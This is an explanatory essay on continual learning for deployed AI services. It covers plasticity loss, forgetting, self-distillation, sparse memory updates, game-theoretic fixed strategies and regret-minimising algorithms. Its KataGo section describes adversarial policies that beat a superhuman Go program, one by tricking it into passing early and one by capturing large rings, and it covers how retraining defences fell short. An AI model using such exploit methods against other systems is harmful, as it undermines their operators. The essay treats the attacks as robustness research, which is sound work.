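*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network gets worse at learning new tasks, separately from whether it forgets old ones. The study used a long sequence of equally difficult tasks drawn from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Pairing ImageNet's 1,000 categories gives about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The network trained on one pair, was tested on new pictures of that pair, and moved on to the next. It never had to remember an earlier pair, so a falling score could only mean that it was getting worse at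 learning.

On the early tasks, the networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers to build up complex features, and at some learning rates they did worse. Accuracy fell across a wide range of network designs and training settings, though these affected when the fall began.

A second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The network started with five categories and gained five more at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. The earlier training improved accuracy at first, but reduced it after 40 categories. With all 100, the network trained in stages was 5 per cent less accurate than the new one.

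They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement-learning method did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps before collapsing, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every attempt. In reinforcement learning the data change whenever the learner's behaviour does, so a service could lose plasticity even if the world around it stayed the same.

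Part of the trouble comes from units that stop responding. Many networks use units that output 0 when their total input is negative. Suppose a unit has one input, equal to 1, and a weight of −0.5. It outputs 0, and would still output 0 if the weight rose slightly to −0.4. The gradient is therefore zero, so the weight won't change however wrong the network's answer is. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the number of units active less than 1 per cent of the time rose quickly, and the remaining units became less varied. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) measures each unit's firing rate, the fraction of inputs that activate it, and finds that the spread of these rates changes with plasticity across several methods, benchmarks and kinds of network. An operator might be able to use such a measure as a warning before performance falls.

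Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation. It trains the network in the ordinary way, but at each step it also resets a tiny proportion of the less-used units to random starting values, so the network always has some fresh units to learn with. This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the CIFAR-100 experiment and gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that only methods that keep injecting random variety can preserve plasticity indefinitely. But in their own experiments, a penalty on large weights, with no randomness, let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. With the walking robot, that penalty kept the weights so small that the robot couldn't settle into a good way of walking. Even continual backpropagation needed a slight version of the penalty there, though, because its results depended heavily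 on the settings without it.

None of these experiments measured how well a network remembered tasks it had stopped practising. A unit that is seldom active may be useless, or it may store something needed only once a year, and resetting it would then cause forgetting. Dohare and colleagues also worked with small networks, because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. Ren and colleagues argue that the same process operates in language models. Updates change the internal structure through which later learning signals pass, so that less of each signal gets through. If so, a company that periodically trains a new model from scratch can avoid the problem, while a service that only updates its current weights will continue to have it.

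### Learning from the model's own answers

Developers usually teach a language model a new task by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to copy supplied answers. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own successful answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether the two methods cause different amounts of forgetting.

They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They measured new learning with unseen problems from the task being taught. To measure how much the models retained, they tested the language model on six established benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings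 to compare the best combinations of learning and remembering.

Reinforcement learning improved scores on the new task and left scores on old tasks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by lowering the old ones. In mathematics, even a small gain on the new task from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in scores on old tasks.

The explanation turns on how far training moves the model's answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer. It is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ:

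KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

where π₀ is the model before training, π is the model afterwards, and the sum runs over the possible answers y. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this quantity, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. In a small experiment with images, a curve based on it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models for 71 per cent. In the image experiment, the size of the weight changes accounted for between 34 and 58 per cent, depending on how they measured it. The 58 per cent included a measure that weighted each change by its Fisher importance, as EWC does, so watching the model's answers was more informative than watching its weights.

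Suppose a model gives answer X a probability of 0.6, Y 0.3 and Z 0.1, and both Y and Z are correct. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. If it keeps the correct answers in their existing proportions, Y ends up with 0.75 and Z with 0.25. If the model instead learns to copy a human demonstrator who always writes Z, the probability of Z rises to 1. Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the original. The KL divergence from the new model to the old is about 0.9 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

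Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, a basic form of reinforcement learning ends at the successful model closest to the original. They measure closeness in the proof from the new model to the old, but their best predictor of forgetting uses the opposite direction. Both directions predicted forgetting well in the image experiment.

Two further comparisons tested whether reinforcement learning had any other advantage. In the image experiment, the model had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any even digit for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. Each image had several correct labels, so it was possible to calculate the ones closest to the model's existing answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, a method that learned only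 from the model's own correct answers did about as well as full reinforcement learning, so penalising wrong answers didn't explain why reinforcement learning forgot less.

The relation can't hold for every model. In the two-weight example, (0, 1) and (0, 2) both predict 0 on task B, so their answers to the new task have shifted equally, but only one has forgotten task A. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why larger shifts damage old knowledge, or whether the relation holds in the largest models. The relation still gives some reason to expect less forgetting from Cursor's coding models, which learn from users' reactions to the models' own suggestions, than from models trained to copy other people's code.

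### A model that teaches itself from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but a company often has only examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method for learning from examples while still training on the model's own answers.

The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question, an expert's answer, and an instruction to respond in its own way, while the student receives only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This trains the model on the expert's answer as the model itself would express it.

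On a tool-use benchmark, the untrained model solved 42 per cent of problems alone and 100 per cent when given the relevant demonstration, so with the demonstration it was a capable teacher. It also stayed closer to its original behaviour, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary copying.

Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model with 7 billion weights chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another, and tested each skill on unseen problems. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined soon after training moved to the next. With SDFT, the model learned all three and largely kept them. They also tested the model's older general abilities on the same six benchmarks as *RL's Razor*. Of the methods they tested, only SDFT improved the new task without a significant loss on these benchmarks.

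In another test, the model learned about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training data ended. With SDFT, it answered 89 per cent of questions correctly in every detail, compared with 80 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98 and 80 per cent. A model without this extra training scored 91 and 100 per cent when it received the correct article with each question. Changing the weights therefore gave no accuracy advantage on this test over supplying the right document, though in practice software would have to find that document reliably.

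SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its input. SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, four points better at 7 billion, and seven points better at 14 billion. The student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, which had been given a text when the student had not. The method was also poor at making larger changes in how a model responds, such as getting a model that answers directly to reason at length first. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines further failures of such methods in models that already reason this way.

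SDFT did poorly on changing Wikipedia facts, and its score on unchanged facts halved, but *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a modified version of the method. In that version, the teacher was the model from the previous stage and was given no demonstration. When a fact changes, such a teacher still gives the old answer, just as the old two-weight model still outputs 1 when task B requires 0. The Berkeley researchers call the failure to revise outdated beliefs "catastrophic memorizing". Their result is good evidence against using an outdated teacher, but it doesn't show how the original method would handle the same facts.

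### Changing a few memory slots

Sparse memory finetuning reduces interference by changing very few weights at a time. Lin and colleagues, mainly at Meta, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight language model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of numbers. For every token, the model looks up a few relevant slots and combines their contents. If a new fact and an old ability use different slots, training on the fact doesn't affect the ability, just as training on one task in the two-weight model doesn't affect another task that shares no inputs with it.

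Some slots are useful for almost everything, such as predicting grammar, so updating every slot that a new fact uses would still cause forgetting. Lin and colleagues borrow a formula from document search to find the slots that are specific to the new material. A slot's score is its share of all the look-ups in the current batch, multiplied by

log [(|B| + 1) / (b + 1)]

where |B| is the number of batches in a sample of general text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that receives 10 per cent of the current look-ups but appears in 999 of those batches scores about 0.0001. A slot with only 1 per cent of the look-ups that appears in just nine of them scores about 0.046. The method would update the second and leave the first alone.

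In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Sparse memory finetuning updated only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step. Lin and colleagues tested new learning with questions about those facts, and old knowledge with a separate question set, NaturalQuestions. The score on the old questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71 per cent with LoRA and by 11 per cent with sparse memory finetuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well.

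Lin and colleagues used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) for the sparse method because it worked best there, but they report that the sparse method also forgot less when all three methods used the same optimiser. Both of their tests were about facts, which is a more important limit. A skill such as careful debugging may depend on much more of the network than a fact, which may fit into a few slots. The background sample also stays fixed, so the scores don't directly protect anything learned since training on the new facts began.

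Most existing language models have no such memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models that have already been trained. It again finds rapid learning with little forgetting, while models trained the ordinary way, by updating all the weights, learned little and got much worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also tests another way of choosing slots, which protected old knowledge better when the new material gave a weak learning signal. The best way to choose slots therefore depended on the task, and an operator may not know the task in advance if the deployment stream keeps changing.

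### A hundred updates in a row

Most of these experiments involve only a few tasks. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence. One version used arbitrary pairs of symbols, another used made-up facts, and a third used real questions that the model couldn't answer beforehand. The model couldn't keep old examples and wasn't told which set a question came from. After the last update, the researchers tested it on the same questions it had trained on, from all 100 sets.

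With plain training, the model retained 1.2 per cent. The best single remedy raised this to 8.1 per cent. The best overall method raised it to 34.9 per cent by combining generated replay, distillation, a penalty on changing important weights, and a new LoRA adapter for each set, which was then merged into the main weights. The model learned each new set almost perfectly when trained on it, so nearly all of the loss came from forgetting.

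On the real questions, the separate gains from replay and merged adapters sum to 13.9 points, but using the two remedies together added 46.9. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest combinations lost half of what they had learned after 19 to 44 further updates, depending on the kind of question, compared with one or two updates for plain training.

Part of the reason may be that the model rehearsed so little old material. It generated 300 practice sequences before each update. By the hundredth set of questions, that was about three sequences for each earlier set, if they were evenly spread, while each set had originally contained 50 or 100 questions. A company that is allowed to keep its old data should do better.

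Every method, including the combined ones, suffered catastrophic forgetting on separate tests of mathematics and general knowledge. One method, which gave each training set its own adapter and discouraged overlap between the adapters, preserved much more of these abilities on two of the three versions, but improved retention of the sets themselves only slightly. Researchers therefore need to measure retention of recent training separately from retention of older abilities.

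At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, 100 updates take about three weeks. The comparison with the experiment is loose, because programmers bring Composer the same kinds of work every day, so it keeps practicing common tasks without anyone arranging it. Abilities that users rarely need don't get this practice. These might include an old programming language, an emergency procedure or a refusal taught in safety training. A penalty or a replay sample can protect these abilities only if the developers thought to include them.

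*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* warns that testing only at the end of each task can miss forgetting that occurs between tests and is later repaired. Such a lapse may do no harm in a laboratory, but people using a self-updating service rely on the model during the lapse.

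## Does an adaptive opponent force a service to keep learning?

Updating a deployed model can degrade what it learned earlier, so a company needs a good reason to do it. One common reason is that the service's opponents keep changing their methods. But in some contests, a player can keep one fixed strategy and still be safe against opponents who have studied it for years.

### A fixed strategy that nobody can beat

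In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns s − p on average. Paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. A player who chooses each move a third of the time earns

⅓(s − p) + ⅓(r − s) + ⅓(p − r) = 0

The terms cancel for any values of r, p and s. The opponent gains nothing from knowing this strategy in full, as long as the individual choices stay random.

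Equal mixing is a minimax strategy: it makes the player's worst possible average result as good as it can be. This guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a minimax strategy is also part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, explain that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy in such a game can't lose on average if the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in each role.

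A player who always mixes rock, paper and scissors equally gives up some profit. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round, while equal mixing earns 0. After 100 rounds, the paper player is about 25 points ahead. If the opponent then switches to scissors, the paper player loses a point every round, and the lead is gone after about 25 more rounds. Brown and Sandholm point out that a player who leaves the equilibrium to exploit a weakness becomes exploitable too, except in certain restricted cases, because the opponent may change strategy at any time.

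Rock-paper-scissors understates how much a fixed strategy can win, because a player who picks the three moves at random with equal probability only breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. If the game had a fourth move, feather, that lost to the other three, the same strategy would still be safe, and it would gain an average of 0.1 points a round against an opponent who played feather one time in ten. Complicated games offer many chances for such blunders, so a fixed strategy can win heavily without learning anything about its opponent.

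### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee holds only if there are exactly two players with opposed interests and the designer knows every possible move and its payoff. Few commercial services meet these conditions.

In games with more than two players, equilibrium strategies that the players calculate separately may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any equal spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. On a clock face, one of three players might calculate 12, 4 and 8 and stand at 12, while another calculates 1, 5 and 9 and stands at 1. Each has followed an equilibrium, but they end up almost side by side. A player who could watch the others and move would do better.

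Minimax play is also wasteful when interests partly coincide. Suppose a coding assistant doesn't know whether a project uses the old or the new name of a function, and scores 1 for the right name and 0 for the wrong one. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of 0.5 even if the programmer is hostile and tries to be unpredictable. But she wants the right name too, so an assistant that takes account of her earlier choices can score close to 1.

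Opponents can also invent new moves. Suppose they discover dynamite, which beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. Against a service that still mixes rock, paper and scissors equally, dynamite earns its user an average of a third of a point per round, so the old strategy is no longer safe. Once both players can use dynamite, mixing rock, scissors and dynamite equally is safe, and this strategy can also stay fixed. The new move therefore forces one new release, but not continuous learning. The service still loses points until that release arrives. At 1,000 rounds a day, it loses about 10,000 points if the release takes 30 days and about 333 if it takes one day.

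This repair is easy only because the designers know what dynamite beats. If they have to find out by losing to it, someone must learn from the deployment stream, but periodic retraining would be enough.

### Two poker programs

Even a two-player zero-sum game with known rules can be too large to solve exactly. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so Brown and Sandholm (2017) gave their program Libratus an approximate strategy. The exploitability of such a strategy is how much more it would lose against a worst-case opponent than an exact solution would.

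Libratus first played against itself in a simplified version of poker in which, for example, a bet of $101 counted as $100. For each decision, it calculated what the other actions would have earned and made the better ones more likely in future. This produced a "blueprint" strategy for the whole game. In the later betting rounds of a real hand, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached.

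Simplifying the game left gaps that an opponent might find and keep using. A third part of Libratus looked for bets the professionals had made that the blueprint left out, and overnight it computed a strategy for some of those missing branches. According to Sandholm, as reported by Carnegie Mellon University, AI programs typically learn to exploit an opponent's mistakes, which exposes them if the opponent changes strategy. Libratus instead looked for weaknesses in its own strategy.

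The professionals' bets only influenced which situations Libratus analyzed, while the rules of poker determined what it learned about them. A player could have made the program waste computation on an unimportant bet size but couldn't have taught it to fold good hands. A coding assistant that learns from which suggestions users accept has no such protection, because its users both create the situations and judge what it does in them.

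Libratus beat four leading professionals over 20 days and 120,000 hands. According to HPCwire's *CMU Paper Reveals Libratus Winning Poker Strategy* (2017), it won $1.8 million in chips, or about $15 a hand. Poker researchers measure margins in thousandths of a big blind, which is a compulsory opening bet, and Libratus won by 147 of these per hand. We can't tell from the overall result how much of this margin came from the repairs.

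Pluribus, the later program, plays against five opponents and does not adjust to their habits. It searches for a good action during each hand, so an opponent's bet affects its reply, but it keeps no record of how that opponent tends to play. The search allows for each player continuing in any of four ways: following the blueprint, or leaning towards folding, calling or raising. This discourages plans that work only if the others behave as expected. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or about $144 at cloud prices, so the developers could have afforded to recompute it often.

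Pluribus had no guarantee against losing in six-player poker, but it won a 10,000-hand match against professionals. According to Carnegie Mellon University, 13 professionals took part, five at a time. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* gives the margin as 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand and calls this a very high rate. Two more professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program and lost by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Brown said that Pluribus wins even when professionals have time to observe its strategy and adapt.

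This is good evidence that a service can compete with adaptive people without learning from them. But people have only a limited chance of finding a rare flaw in 10,000 hands, and the professionals couldn't practise against a private copy, unlike the researchers who attacked the Go program KataGo.

### What happened when attackers could practise on KataGo

Go is also a two-player zero-sum game, so a safe fixed strategy exists in principle. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, only approximates it. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit, so more visits per move mean a more thorough search.

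In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early and so ending the game while behind. It won 99.9 per cent of games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Without changing KataGo's weights, the researchers then added a rule that it must not pass while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

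They then trained an adversary against the repaired version, and it found a worse flaw. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until a move before the capture. The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but a Go expert on the team learned the strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

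From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The adversary won less and less often, until it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness.

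| Version attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence against rings | Original ring | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence against rings | Original ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, trained on them for longer | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
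| December 2023, trained on them for longer | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, also trained on both December attacks | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
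| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

KataGo plays at a superhuman level with only 512 visits. More search helps, but it is not a practical fix, because at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The attackers had a great advantage because they could practise on a target that didn't change. The separately trained adversary needed about 500 days of computing on one graphics processor, which would take two and a half days on 200, to win 60 per cent of games at 256 visits. At that speed, a version replaced monthly would be exposed for most of the month. A version that changed every hour would be harder to practise on. Tseng and colleagues suggest this kind of defence, in which the victim updates while the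 adversary is still learning, but leave it to future work.

Frequent updates might not have been enough, though. KataGo's developer kept adding new attacks to its training, and the version in the nine-round experiment learned to beat each adversary it faced, but most of the new attacks that succeeded were still rings. A novice who has been told about the danger can defend against rings of different shapes, whereas the networks seem to have learned about particular rings without learning the general rule. More updates of the same kind would have added more examples of rings, from which the networks were already failing to generalise.

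Neither side has a clear advantage in computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so a defender who notices each attack early can block it with relatively little. But training the separate adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train its victim. Training KataGo against a much larger collection of attacks could plausibly make exploiting it eventually require too much computation to be practical. A company could build that collection through tested releases as well as through online updates, as long as the releases come quickly enough.

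### Adapting with frozen weights

Some systems adapt during an episode, such as a match or a conversation, without changing their weights. RL², a reinforcement-learning method from 2016, does this with a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers forward from one step to the next as a memory. The memory changes according to

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, oₜ, aₜ, rₜ; θ)

where h is the memory, o is what the system observes, a is its action, r is the reward and θ stands for the weights. During training, the developers give the network many different tasks, with several attempts at each, and adjust θ to raise the total reward over all the attempts. A network scores well if it uses the early attempts to discover what works. After release, θ stays fixed and only h changes. DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent), from 2023, applies the same idea on a larger scale in a simulated three-dimensional world, where it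 can work out an unfamiliar task over a few attempts.

A simple rock-paper-scissors program can adapt in the same sense. For 20 rounds it plays each move with equal probability while counting the opponent's moves, then it plays whatever beats the most common one. Against the player who favours rock, it will probably switch to paper and earn about 0.25 a round. The count resets to zero before the next match and the program's rule never changes, but an opponent who knows the rule can play rock for 20 rounds and then scissors, winning every round until the count of scissors catches up. Freezing the weights doesn't restore the minimax guarantee if the behaviour still depends on what the opponent has done.

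This arrangement leaves most of a service's scope unchanged, since the task and permitted actions stay the same and training on the objective stops at release. The tested behaviour is harder to define. Testers can examine the same weights that users will get, start every test from an empty memory and replay any sequence that caused trouble. But 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors allow an opponent about 3.5 billion different sequences of moves, so testers can only sample them. The empty memory also helps attackers, who can repeat a successful trick in the next episode because the system has no record of the last one. And the system may adapt badly to something like dynamite if nothing similar appeared in its training.

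Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report, restates its point that a service need not learn while performing. Shah adds that this doesn't answer the usual worry, which is about systems that learn or plan after release, such as online learners, systems trained to learn, and ordinary systems with access to an external memory. Pluribus supports Drexler's point, since it performs very well without learning from its opponents. But RL² learns in its memory while its weights stay frozen, which supports Shah's point, because an inspector who checked only the weights would miss that learning.

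### Whether learners will outcompete tested releases

A service that can manage without learning may still lose customers to one that learns. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that systems that act and learn ("agents") will outcompete those that only give people information ("tools").

Gwern's economic reason is that human approval is slow. If a person accounts for half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. Businesses and armies will therefore be under pressure to remove the person. This is a strong argument for letting systems act on their own, but it is no reason to let their weights change in use. KataGo and Pluribus choose their moves without human approval, though their weights or blueprints stay fixed during play.

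The other reason is that a system learns better if it can choose what to try. Gwern cites AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, which learned to predict human moves from records and then far surpassed human players by playing against itself. But AlphaGo explored during training. Where no simulator exists, a company can release frozen versions that try a range of permitted actions, then use the results in the central upgrades that Drexler proposed. This takes longer than learning online, and Cursor's need for fresh data shows that the delay is a disadvantage.

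Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only give information, so it can do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. That condition matters a lot against an opponent. A rock-paper-scissors player who can mix equally or exploit a pattern has more options than one who always mixes equally, but will still do worse if an opponent plants a false pattern.

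Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubts that bounded services can be both safe and competitive. He argues that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but that weaker services are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. He also expects a system that learns new tasks as quickly as people do to be more efficient than one that needs retraining for each task, and he thinks the faster learner would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

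Periodic upgrades answer part of this. Today's language models take on many new tasks from instructions alone, with frozen weights, and their makers can add abilities in the next release, so a service doesn't have to update itself to pick up tasks quickly. But this ability leaves the service's task less strictly limited, which was Ngo's concern, and a good testing schedule won't change that. It also won't address his worry about a system that coordinates many services. Such a system might need very long episodes to carry out and monitor its plans, and its objective would then extend far into the future even if its weights never changed.

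For an operator with hostile users, the choice between live learning and tested releases depends on how much damage an attack does before the next release. Composer's five-hour cycle shows that tested releases need not take months. Simple rules can work even faster. A coding company could block a malicious package as soon as someone reported it, without retraining, and the rule against early passing stopped one attack on KataGo completely. The hardest case is an opponent who keeps inventing attacks that no simple rule can block and does serious harm before even a short test can finish. The operator must then either let the service learn from the attacks as they arrive or shut it down until a tested version is ready.

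## What can a continuously learning system guarantee against an opponent?

Even if an opponent chooses all of its data, a learner can guarantee that in the long run it will do almost as well, on average, as the best single option on a fixed list. Both are judged on the events that actually occurred. The mathematics is solid, but this comparison ignores that the opponent might have behaved differently if the learner had, which matters for a deployed service.

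### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

Suppose the company behind the coding assistant has ten frozen filters for spotting malicious packages. In each round it applies one of them, and afterwards it works out how badly each of the ten would have done, as a loss between 0 (caught everything) and 1 (missed everything). The company's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single filter:

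R = Σₜ ℓₜ(iₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i)

where iₜ is the filter it used in round t and ℓₜ(i) is the loss of filter i in that round. If the company lost 3,100 in total and the best filter would have lost 3,000, its regret is 100.

Any rule that chooses filters without randomness fails against an opponent who knows the rule. For example, if the learner always uses the filter with the lowest total loss so far, attackers can predict the next filter and choose an attack that it misses. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a short proof for all such rules. In each round, the opponent gives a loss of 1 to the filter the rule is about to choose and 0 to the rest. After 10,000 rounds the learner has lost 10,000. Those losses are spread over ten filters, so at least one filter has lost no more than 1,000, and the regret is at least 9,000.

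Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, avoids this by choosing at random:

1. Give every option a score of 1.
2. Choose an option at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total score.
3. Observe every option's loss ℓ, and multiply that option's score by e^(−ηℓ).
4. Go back to step 2 for the next round.

Researchers usually call the scores "weights", but they are not the weights of a neural network. The learning rate η sets how much each loss lowers a filter's score. With three filters and η = 0.69, a loss of 1 halves a score. If only the first filter loses 1 in the first round, the scores become ½, 1 and 1, and the probabilities become 20, 40 and 40 per cent. If only the second filter loses 1 in the next round, the probabilities become 25, 25 and 50 per cent. Hedge's expected loss over the two rounds is ⅓ + 0.4, or about 0.73. The third filter lost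 nothing, so the expected regret is also about 0.73.

For N options, the expected regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, as de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues show in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013). The first term is large if Hedge reacts too slowly to find a good option, and the second is large if it overreacts to each round. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two equal and gives

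expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107, or 0.011 a round. The bound holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm and everything that has happened so far, as long as it doesn't know the next random draw. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. A company that doesn't know T in advance can guess it and restart with a larger guess each time the guess proves too small, though this makes the bound somewhat larger.

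Hedge solves the paper player's problem in rock-paper-scissors. Payoffs in that game run from −1 to 1, so the bound doubles, to about 0.015 points a round for three moves and 10,000 rounds. Hedge's expected loss is no more than that against any opponent, which makes it almost as safe as mixing the three moves equally. Against the opponent who favoured rock, its expected gain is at least 0.235 points a round.

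The guarantee is looser if the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. A company often can't tell what a filter it never ran would have done. EXP3, a variant of Hedge for this case, has a bound of √(7TN ln N), which is about 1,270 for the same 10 options and 10,000 rounds.

Hedge never changes the filters, so the company can test all ten in advance and be sure that the service will never apply an eleventh. But it can't predict how often the service will apply each one, because the attackers influence the losses. They can avoid the tricks that the third filter misses until Hedge is using it almost all the time, and then switch to those tricks. Hedge will shift away from that filter, and its regret will stay within the bound, but the attackers will have chosen which filter was in use and when. If they invent a trick that beats all ten, every filter loses 1 in every round, so the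 company's regret is zero.

Hedge's bound applies only to choices from a fixed list. It doesn't cover an assistant that adjusts billions of weights, because each update creates an option that wasn't on the list. Similar bounds exist for continuously adjustable settings when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but a deep network's loss is not convex.

### When the opponent reacts

Hartline notes that the classical model of online learning assumes that an action affects only the current round's payoff. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what happens when this assumption is false. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the learner's opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

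A learner that defects for 100 rounds against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. To calculate its regret, we hold the opponent's moves fixed (one cooperation followed by 99 defections) and compare that total with the 3 that constant cooperation would have earned against them. Defection did better against those moves, so the learner has no regret. But if it had actually cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 300.

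Hedge falls into this trap because defecting always scores more within a single round, 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. With two options and a learning rate tuned for 10,000 rounds, Hedge's probability of defecting would pass 90% before round 500, and it would score about 1 a round from then on.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the comparison behind ordinary regret as an impossible situation, in which the opponent responds to one sequence of moves while the player secretly plays another. A learner can therefore lower its regret by making the alternatives look bad, without doing any better itself. They propose policy regret instead. If fₜ is the loss in round t given the whole history of the learner's moves x₁ to xₜ, then

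policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

with an average over the learner's random choices. The second sum replaces the earlier moves as well as the current one, so it includes the opponent's reactions to them. The constant defector has a policy regret of 196 over 100 rounds. The constant cooperator has none, but its ordinary regret is 200, because on the record of an opponent who always cooperated, defecting would have earned 5 a round instead of 3. The two measures rank these players in opposite orders. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) accordingly finds no natural interpretation for ordinary regret when the opponent adapts.

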